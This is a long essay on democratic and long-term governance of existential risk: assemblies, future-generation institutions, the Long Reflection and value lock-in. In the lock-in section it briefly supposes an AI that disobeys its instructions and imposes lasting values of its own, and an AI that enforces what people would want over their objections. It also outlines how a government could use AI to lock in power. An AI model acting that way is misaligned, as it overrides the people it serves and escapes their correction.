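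Discussion may not close the gap either. In a 2022 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 experts and 89 forecasters with excellent records on other questions debated such risks for months, but the two groups' estimates barely converged. The experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the forecasters' was 1%.

Cremer and Kemp mostly apply the accuracy argument to researchers, where it is more plausible. A volcanologist, a historian and a farmer may notice different ways for the world's food supply to fail. But the advantage of diversity depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities and ability mattered more for hard technical problems. *The more the merrier?* suggests that large groups may not be preferable for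 complex problems whose right answer is hard to demonstrate. Most questions about extinction are of this kind.

The theorem assumes that everyone scores solutions in the same way, which fails when people are choosing values. Suppose plan D in the example is to settle the galaxy, and Bob, as a steward of the Earth, thinks it is worse than plan C. Ann will want to move from C to D, Bob will want to move back, and the theorem offers no way to settle their disagreement. Landemore's argument requires a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the vote, but sets aside the question of what makes a choice right. Ann and Bob may still help each other find new options, such as delaying settlement, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to rank futures correctly.

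*The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* argues that random selection makes better use of diversity than elections or rule by the knowledgeable. It also concludes that the value of diversity isn't enough to show that democratic deliberation beats every undemocratic alternative, since a dictator could also consult a diverse panel.

### Famine, war and extreme measures

Cremer and Kemp also describe democracy as a fail-safe. They think ordinary citizens would almost never agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a minuscule improvement in the chance of an intergalactic utopia, while the techno-utopian approach could recommend it. Voters have a reason to refuse because they could be among the people sacrificed.

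Supporters of wider participation cite research that democracies prevent famine, though not malnutrition. The economist Amartya Sen attributes this to a free press, which reports the hunger, and to voters, who punish governments that ignore it. Malnutrition kills more slowly and attracts less attention, so voters are less likely to punish politicians for it. A small yearly chance of an engineered pandemic attracts even less attention until the pandemic happens, and voters could not punish a government after a pandemic that caused extinction.

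Cremer and Kemp also report that democracy makes war less likely, and that votes for women reduced violent conflict further. The best-established finding is that democracies rarely fight each other, but they have fought many wars against non-democracies. Voters also can't restrain a project they haven't heard of, such as the secret American project that built the first atomic bombs.

Public restraint may not extend to foreigners. Cremer and Kemp cite surveys that found little support for using nuclear weapons, but the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino got a different result in 2017 when they described a specific war. A clear majority of Americans would have approved of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. This suggests that voters guard better against dangers to themselves than against dangers to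 people who cannot vote in their country.

This evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that democratic control makes it harder for a government to knowingly sacrifice its own citizens. That protection is valuable when experts propose extreme measures. The evidence is much weaker on whether democracies would prevent a catastrophe that nobody intends and few people expect.

### Citizens' assemblies

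Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies as well as elections. In *Politics Without Politicians* (2026), Landemore goes further and argues that ordinary people chosen by lot could govern better than politicians. Porter's review, *Policy by the People*, gives the experiments so far a mixed verdict.

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought 150 randomly selected people together for seven weekends in 2019 and 2020. The government asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. They questioned experts and made 149 proposals, including a law against "ecocide", the mass destruction of nature. President Emmanuel Macron immediately rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many others. The members met again in 2021 and gave the response to their work an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

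Six parliamentary committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK. The organisers chose its 108 members to match the population on several traits, including education and concern about climate change. Over six weekends in 2020, the members worked out how Britain could reach net zero emissions by 2050. Large majorities supported wind power and a tax that rises as people fly more, but only about a third supported nuclear power. Many experts would disagree with them about nuclear power, perhaps partly over facts and partly over which risks people are willing to live with.

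The Global Assembly of 2021 tried to do the same for the whole world with 100 people. Its organisers chose places by a lottery weighted by population, and local groups recruited candidates in each place. A second lottery selected members to match the world's population by sex, age and other traits. They met online, with interpreters, and issued a declaration for the Glasgow climate conference. It called for making ecocide a crime, among other measures, but governments did not have to respond.

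These assemblies show that ordinary people can master a complicated subject and recommend measures that would require sacrifices from them. But there is no agreed way to judge whether their recommendations were better than an expert panel's.

A decision in South Australia had longer-term consequences. In 2016 the state government asked a jury of more than 300 citizens whether to store other countries' nuclear waste, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. An official inquiry had recommended pursuing the idea, but two-thirds of the jury rejected it under any circumstances. They cited the lack of Aboriginal consent, doubtful economic forecasts and distrust of the government, so even this debate was largely about the present. None of these four bodies had to consider whether humanity should settle space, or how much risk of extinction is acceptable in return for other benefits.

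### Public deliberation about AI

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to guide technology, has run several exercises on AI. In 2023 it worked with OpenAI to have about 1,000 Americans rank their concerns about AI risks. In a separate project with Anthropic, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that won broad support. The participants never discussed the rules face to face, so the project was closer to an interactive poll than to a citizens' assembly.

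In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) describe Recursive Public, a project that let participants help set the agenda. It built on a Taiwanese scheme for bringing public opinion into policy. People wrote short statements about AI and voted anonymously on one another's. A language model grouped their arguments into a list of priorities, and a further round on one priority produced policy guidelines.

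Such tools make large consultations cheaper, but a model's summary could leave out an unusual concern. Lazar and Manuali think language models can help citizens find information and hold leaders to account, but want them kept well away from formal democratic decisions. Large technology companies funded many of these projects, which some critics call "democracy-washing".

The Statement on Superintelligence would give the public much more power. The Future of Life Institute released it in October 2025. Its signatories, who range from Hinton and Bengio to Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published, 64% said superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable,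 or should never be built. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

The poll is good evidence that Americans dislike the current race, but it doesn't settle what would count as enough support to lift a ban. The statement specifies neither a threshold nor which countries' publics must agree. It also favours supporters of a ban, which would stay in place if people were evenly divided. Someone who hopes superintelligence will cure a fatal disease might ask why a ban doesn't need the same level of support as a launch.

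### The public's right to decide

People may have a right to a say even if they judge no better than experts. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether experts in ethics or everyone affected should choose the values that AI systems follow. They distinguish instrumental reasons for democracy, which concern its results, from non-instrumental ones, which concern whether anyone may impose a decision on others.

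Wider participation might produce better decisions because people often know their own interests best. Another reason is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of 101 voters independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, and a larger electorate will do better. If each has a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters' judgements are seldom independent, and that a group of experts could also take a majority vote. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, so people who favour democracy because they doubt that moral questions have one cannot easily rely on it.

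They think the non-instrumental argument about coercion is more promising than the one about illegitimate authority, because an AI system can easily restrict what people do without giving them orders. If your AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its designers are restricting you according to values you may not share. But this isn't coercion if you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. Experts could therefore avoid coercing people by ensuring that everyone can choose between systems with different values. Experts might also justify their own choice of values with a rule for moral uncertainty, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness.

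In most existential-risk decisions, people can't opt out by switching to another system. Someone who objects to launching a superintelligence can't escape the consequences if others launch it, so the argument from coercion is stronger here than in the case of the assistant. But democratic procedures themselves depend on values, such as equality, that some of the people affected may reject, and a deeply divided public may agree on too little to regulate anything. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public input. For existential risks, experts could estimate what a measure would do, and citizens could decide whether the risks of adopting or rejecting it are acceptable.

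### Obstacles to an assembly on extinction

Climate assemblies call expert witnesses to help with technical questions. That works less well for AI, because experts disagree so much about the risks that whoever picks the witnesses could determine the result. Assembly members could reduce this problem by choosing some witnesses themselves and hearing experts who disagree question each other.

Some evidence is too dangerous to share. An assembly on engineered pandemics could learn how many people a virus might kill without learning how to make it, but its members would have to trust the scientists who had seen the details. A few citizens with security clearance could check those details, but the rest of the public would then have to trust those citizens.

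Money is a smaller obstacle to citizens' assemblies than speed. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000 and France's climate convention cost more than €5 million, while the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. But an assembly takes months, and an emergency may allow only days, so citizens could decide in advance which emergency powers a government may use and when those powers expire.

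A worldwide assembly of 100 people has one member for roughly every 80 million people. If 1% of humanity holds some view, a randomly chosen assembly of that size has about a 37% chance of including nobody who holds it. Many people also decline to take part, and fewer than one in ten of the 30,000 British households invited replied. In a dictatorship, those who accept may be afraid to speak freely.

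Whoever writes an assembly's question has a lot of power over its conclusions. Parliament asked the British assembly how to reach net zero by 2050, so members couldn't recommend abandoning the target. Two charitable foundations paid most of the cost. An assembly that a donor or AI company asked how to build superintelligence safely would likewise start by assuming that somebody should build it. Letting members change the question would help, as would funding from several sources that disagree with each other.

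Every possible assembly member is also alive today and has an interest in the present. Surveys suggest that people care about future generations but hesitate to pay to help them. Support for flight taxes in the British assembly suggests that deliberation can make people more willing to accept costs, but those members expected to see some of the benefits themselves. An assembly on risks to people a thousand years from now would ask its members to accept sacrifices whose benefits would mostly come long after they had died.

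## Can people who do not yet exist be represented, or the choice be left to them?

Most of the people who might be affected by a decision about extinction or space settlement don't exist yet. They can't vote or join a debate, and nobody knows what they will value.

Present choices also affect who will exist. A policy on energy or transport changes when people meet and have children, so within a few generations different people are born than would have been without it. If these people inherit a polluted world but still have lives worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

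Parfit concluded that a choice can be wrong even if it is worse for no particular person. On this view, an advocate can represent future people without knowing who they will be. For example, anyone living beside a leaking store of nuclear waste in the year 3000 will have reason to want it sealed.

We can predict some of the interests of future people, but not their values. Someone in 1700 who tried to speak for us could have guessed that we would need clean water, but would probably have been wrong about our views on religion, slavery and the rights of women. An institution can therefore protect future people from poisoned rivers with some confidence that they would approve. It has much less basis for claiming to know whether they would want to settle the galaxy.

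### Commissioners, declarations and chambers

Wales has the best-known institution for future generations. Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, a commissioner must regularly report on how public bodies, such as councils and health boards, could better safeguard the ability of future generations to meet their needs. The commissioner can also review a public body and make recommendations. The body must take reasonable steps to follow them unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to address the issue. The Auditor General for Wales also helps oversee these bodies (Minnis, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, 2026).

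The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. Her opposition may have helped, but the first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage, which he could have considered without a commissioner.

In March 2026 a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found that the Future Generations Act had been implemented too slowly. According to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), few people know about the Act, and public bodies still put short-term budget pressures first. The committee also said that the Act lacks the power to hold those bodies to account, and called for reform before the 2030 election. Mick Antoniw, a former minister, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported.

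Part of the problem may be how the commissioner uses the existing powers. In *Progress, challenges and unleashing transformative potential*, a paper for the Institute of Welsh Affairs, Rossiter urges the commissioner to consider a formal review. But those powers do not include setting budgets. The current commissioner has called cuts to preventive healthcare "an act of collective self-sabotage", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*, but cannot reverse them.

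Offices with stronger powers have not lasted, and future people can't defend them from politicians who find them inconvenient. Israel created a parliamentary commissioner in 2001 who could demand information about bills and ask for time to respond to them, but parliament appointed no successor when the first term ended in 2006. Hungary's commissioner, who took office in 2008, could investigate environmental damage and intervene in court cases, but within four years parliament had made the post a deputy's job in the general ombudsman's office.

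The Welsh Act also shows how hard it is to separate people's interests from their values. One of its seven goals is a thriving Welsh language. People in 2200 will need hospitals whatever they believe, but we don't know whether they will want to speak Welsh. Keeping the language alive at least leaves them the choice, since it is very hard to revive a language that nobody speaks.

The UN's 2024 Declaration on Future Generations covers the whole world but has even less force, because it gives no one the right to delay or veto a government's plans. Governments have agreed to review their progress in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028.

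The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill have proposed institutions that would be part of national government. Harris's *Summary* of their 2021 chapter describes four:

- Research institutes within government would study the long-run effects of policy.
- Posterity impact statements would tell legislators how a bill was likely to affect future generations.
- A futures assembly of randomly chosen citizens would have an explicit mandate to represent those generations.
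- An upper house of parliament would represent them with the power to make or block laws.

Supporters of a futures assembly can point to Ireland, where a citizens' assembly set up in 2016 led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. But its members were discussing laws that they and their families would live under, and voters made the final decision. Members of a futures assembly would speak for people not yet born, who could not correct them.

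An upper house would have the same problem and more power. One possible remedy is to let an assembly thirty years later decide how large a pension each member deserves. That would give members a reason to consider the next thirty years, but little reason to look a thousand years ahead.

### Playing the residents of 2060

In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues have tried a method they call Future Design, in which some participants speak as people from the future. In one laboratory experiment, groups of three chose between two sums of money, knowing that the larger sum would reduce what the next group could receive. The share of groups choosing the smaller sum was 28%, compared with 60% when the researchers asked one member of each group to speak for the people who came later.

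The town of Yahaba tried the method in 2015. Groups of residents who discussed the town's future as themselves mostly wanted solutions to current problems, while groups who imagined they were living there in 2060 made more ambitious long-term plans. In a later exercise about the town's water supply, residents supported raising their own water rates by 6% to pay for long-term investment.

These results suggest that people neglect future generations partly because nobody speaks for them when decisions are made. But in the laboratory, everyone knew that the later groups wanted money. In Yahaba, the participants imagined people living in the same town 45 years later, many of whom would be their own children. Someone asked to speak for people in the year 3000 would have to invent them, and a transhumanist and a steward of the Earth would invent very different people. The method seems well suited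 to decisions about water pipes, but much less suited to deciding whether our descendants should be digital.

### Do future people belong to the electorate?

Barrett and Schmidt discuss common theories of legitimacy in *Longtermist political philosophy* (2022). Depending on the theory, a state may rule only if the governed consent, only if it can justify its basic laws to all reasonable citizens, or only if it acts through a fair democratic procedure. A chamber for future generations that kept blocking what voters wanted would seem to fail all of these tests, unless future people count among the governed.

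Whether future people deserve a say depends on why anyone does. One principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. This seems to include future people, but the non-identity problem makes it less clear that a policy affects people who would not have existed without it. Another principle gives a say to everyone a decision binds. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that present governments can't rule over future people, because those people will be able to repeal any law we pass. But Tyler John thinks that whatever makes a state answerable to its living subjects, such as its power to coerce or dominate them, also makes it answerable to later generations.

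Beckman's argument is convincing for tax rates, which a new parliament can change, but it fails for decisions that nobody can undo. No parliament can bring back an extinct species or vote out a dictatorship that controls every soldier and police officer. Future people therefore have their strongest claim to representation in the kind of decision that existential-risk researchers study.

Some writers would let high stakes justify emergency powers. Barrett and Schmidt reply that most theorists deny that a government can become legitimate just by doing enough good. They add that longtermists should be alarmed by a permanent state of emergency, since it could lead to lasting tyranny. They know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found that more democratic countries did better. This doesn't prove that democracy was the cause, because richer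 countries also tend to be more democratic.

A body that can advise, publish and delay fits fairly easily with democracy, because elected legislators still make the final decision. A veto is harder to defend. The strongest case is for a narrow veto that can only stop a government from taking irreversible steps, much as a constitutional court can stop a majority from cancelling the next election. The court can protect later voters' ability to decide without knowing how they will vote.

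### The Long Reflection

We could try to leave the choice to future people instead of guessing what they would choose. Ord's Long Reflection aims to do this. It would begin once humanity had reached existential security, his term for a low level of existential risk. Humanity would then reflect for as long as it needed, and until it had finished it would do nothing irreversible on a large scale, such as redesigning human nature.

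Cremer and Kemp find this order circular because Ord leaves humanity's potential undefined until the end. Ord writes that if we bring humanity to safety, "we will have time to think", and they ask who "we" is. They also doubt that anyone could reach safety without choosing between conflicting values. Universal surveillance and a ban on advanced AI might both reduce the risk of extinction, but people who care most about privacy and people who care most about curing diseases would disagree about which to adopt. Even COVID-19, a much smaller crisis, brought such values into conflict.

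Ord could not keep every future open, because he wants to rule out dystopias. People might disagree about whether a world government that ended war and suppressed religion would be safe or catastrophic.

Cremer and Kemp grant that some losses close off almost every good option, so people can agree to prevent them before deciding which future is best. That answers the objection for extinction and the worst tyrannies, but not for permanent technological stagnation, which closes off some futures and might protect others.

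If humans went extinct, another species or aliens might still shape the long-run future. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that another species would probably rebuild civilisation eventually if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If no species did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If such civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction matters perhaps 75% less than longtermists usually assume. These figures are guesses, and they are irrelevant to anyone who wants humans in particular to survive.

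In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the Long Reflection as one example of "viatopia", a stage from which a society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that would be. He compares us to lost travellers who climb to higher ground before they choose a direction. He suggests that most good futures would require the same things, such as scientific knowledge, material abundance, very little catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war. He would also preserve a wide range of options and help people reflect on their values.

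He calls the list provisional, and some of it is less neutral than it looks. Someone who values the natural world may not want a society to acquire the technology to dismantle planets while it decides whether to dismantle them. More people will also die if waiting delays medical cures.

A long reflection might also require a lot of force, because somebody would have to stop every country and company from settling space while humanity debated for centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the idea, has warned that this would take something like a world government, which might then refuse to give up its power. That government could end up making the choice that the reflection was meant to leave to future people.

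### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a way to avoid imposing today's values. A very capable AI would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. For example, if nearly everyone would want to end a disease but people would still disagree about settling other galaxies, the AI would end the disease but not settle the galaxies.

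The proposal resembles the Long Reflection, except that a machine predicts the result, so people don't have to spend centuries reflecting. But they would have to trust the prediction, since they could not check it by reflecting for that long themselves.

Someone also has to decide whose volition to include. Yudkowsky would start with everyone alive, which is more inclusive than starting with the programmers. Future people, animals and digital minds would then count only as far as living humans would care about them on reflection. Yudkowsky could answer that better-informed humans would surely include them if they deserved it, but women who lacked the vote had good reason not to rely on what men would decide after thinking it over. Adding future people directly doesn't work either, because the AI's own actions would determine which future people exist.

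People might also never agree, however long they reflected. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but even a small difference in direction puts them far apart after a hundred miles. Today's broad agreement about health and wealth may be like the first ten metres, because both are useful for almost any goal. Even two people who became utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences were best, including some that no human has ever had.

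The comparison is less apt if there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover. Moorhouse and MacAskill think agreement is more likely in that case, but that people might still not act on it. If you suspected that years of ethical study would convince you that your partner's interests deserve no special weight, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. A society could likewise learn what its members would recommend if they were wiser, and refuse to do it. An AI that enforced the recommendation would then be overriding the people it was meant to serve.

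### Could this century settle the matter?

We can leave a choice to future people only if they will still be able to make it. Value lock-in, in which one set of values or institutions becomes very hard to change for a very long time, could prevent this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence would make lock-in technically possible. They think institutions run by such AI could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

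MacAskill explains in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* how a dominant government might do it:

1. It trains an AI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives the AI control over the robots and software that do the work of soldiers and police.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that newer versions haven't drifted from its goals.

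MacAskill likens the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Dictators might also use other technologies to stop ageing, or to design citizens who sincerely love them and never need watching. A government wouldn't need all of this at the start. If it could hold power for ten years, it could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure another forty.

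In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill also expects this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-run future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

These estimates are judgements with no track record behind them. MacAskill describes many rulers who tried to wipe out rival beliefs, such as the medieval popes who destroyed the Cathar movement in southern France. This history shows that powerful people often want lock-in but often fail to achieve it, since no empire or church has ever controlled the whole world. The case that the future will be different depends on AI that is extremely capable and reliably follows its instructions, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it will follow them. But an AI that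 does not follow its instructions might also close off the future, by imposing lasting values of its own.

If the danger is real, people could reduce it without first agreeing on an ideal future. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends that major treaties on space and on the rights of digital minds lapse unless governments renew them, and that no single country or company dominate the institutions that govern advanced AI. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests restricting the rush for resources beyond Earth. Whoever reached those resources first might gain a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the sun, and could then dominate everyone else without using military force.

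Delaying space settlement favors its opponents, but supporters lose less by waiting than opponents would lose if settlement went ahead. Supporters can still go later, whereas opponents can't restore a planet that someone has turned into computers. This is a good reason to delay when waiting does little harm, but a weaker one when people will die waiting for the benefits.

### Dividing the universe

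If people never agree on which future is best, they might share the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a peaceful and happy common-sense utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have every other galaxy within reach. Each side would get a future very close to the best it can imagine.

This works because the two sides want different amounts. The table applies the same idea to other views.

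| View | Share that would be enough | What would ruin the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a good human life on Earth | The solar system | An attack on Earth |
| Total utilitarian | No share is enough, since more is always better | Great suffering elsewhere |
| Wants to protect the Earth's nature | The Earth | Damage to the Earth |
| Wants every planet left wild | Everything | Any settlement at all |
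| Wants above all to prevent suffering | No territory, but a say over all of it | Cruelty anywhere |

Groups can also trade. If one group values pleasure and another values wisdom, they might build societies whose members are both happy and wise. But two groups that each want as much as possible of different things will seldom find a mixture that satisfies both. Even a perfect mixture could at most double what each group would get from half the resources. Trade may also be harder between people with similar views than between people with very different ones. Two groups that want to fill the universe with temples to rival gods have little to offer each other, but either could make a deal with an environmentalist.

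Larger groups might gain much more by paying for something they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who own a galaxy each. Everyone can fill their galaxy with copies of themselves or with happy civilisations. They value their own copies a thousand times as much as the civilisations, and other people's copies hardly at all. If they all act alone, each makes copies, which we can count as 1 unit of value. If they all build civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies' worth of something they value at a thousandth of a unit:

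1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

If everyone keeps the agreement, each person is a thousand times better off by their own standards. But someone who breaks it while everyone else keeps it gets 1 unit from their own copies and 999.999 from the other civilisations, or 1,000.999 in total. Each person therefore does slightly better by cheating, and if everyone cheats, each gets only 1. Forethought's researchers looked for voluntary contracts that would solve this problem and were sceptical of those they found. They favour spreading power widely and keeping governments that can tax people to pay for shared goals.

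The method produces what a coalition wants, which others may not value. The researchers assign no value to keeping large parts of space as nature reserves, though they mention that people might agree to do so. Someone who wants every planet left wild would consider this the best proposed use of space. Smaller coalitions can also form. Nationalists who value their own nation's benefit a hundred times as much as a universal good would rather join a billion compatriots than ten billion people worldwide.

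Any division of space also needs a rule for who gets which stars. If each group keeps the stars it reaches first, the groups with the best rockets will own most of the universe, and if governments auction the stars, the richest groups will. MacAskill thinks that distance might make star systems much easier to defend than to attack, so the original owners could keep them indefinitely. Dividing space soon would then let whoever has power now decide much of what the Long Reflection was supposed to leave to later generations.

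The arrangement is most likely to fail when one group does something that horrifies another. Suppose people divide up a hundred galaxies. Ninety-nine hold flourishing societies, and in the last, the owners torture digital minds for entertainment. An observer who values each flourishing galaxy at 1 and the galaxy of torture at −200 would put the total at 99 − 200 = −101, and would think an empty universe better.

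*Beyond Existential Risk* considers the view that there is a limit to how good the future can be, which a happy society on one planet would come close to, but no limit to how bad it can be. Humans could reach roughly 10²² star systems. On this view, even a one in 10²² chance that someone fills them all with suffering would make humanity's survival bad on average. Few people would accept this conclusion, but many accept the milder idea that great suffering can outweigh a lot of happiness.

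Groups can also blackmail each other by threatening to do things the other side finds horrifying. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture billions of them unless a group that does care hands over its territory. *Convergence and Compromise* treats such threats as one of the main dangers of bargaining between moral views, because carrying out even a few could destroy much of the value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that prevented such threats.

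Nearly everyone might agree to outlaw torture everywhere. Enforcing the law would be harder, because the distances that protect each group from invasion would also protect torturers from the police. The groups would disagree about other practices. One might create digital servants who truly enjoy serving, which another might regard as slavery. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a majority could ban something it mildly dislikes, even if a minority values it above everything else.

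People already disagree about whether our successors should be human at all. An online debate from April 2026, *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI might seem empty even without cruelty, with the hope for a "worthy successor" quite unlike us. Supporters of the two views could perhaps live in different galaxies. But if people could veto whatever horrified them, someone who wanted every planet left wild could block settlement altogether. Without such vetoes, each side would have to tolerate what it regarded as an atrocity.
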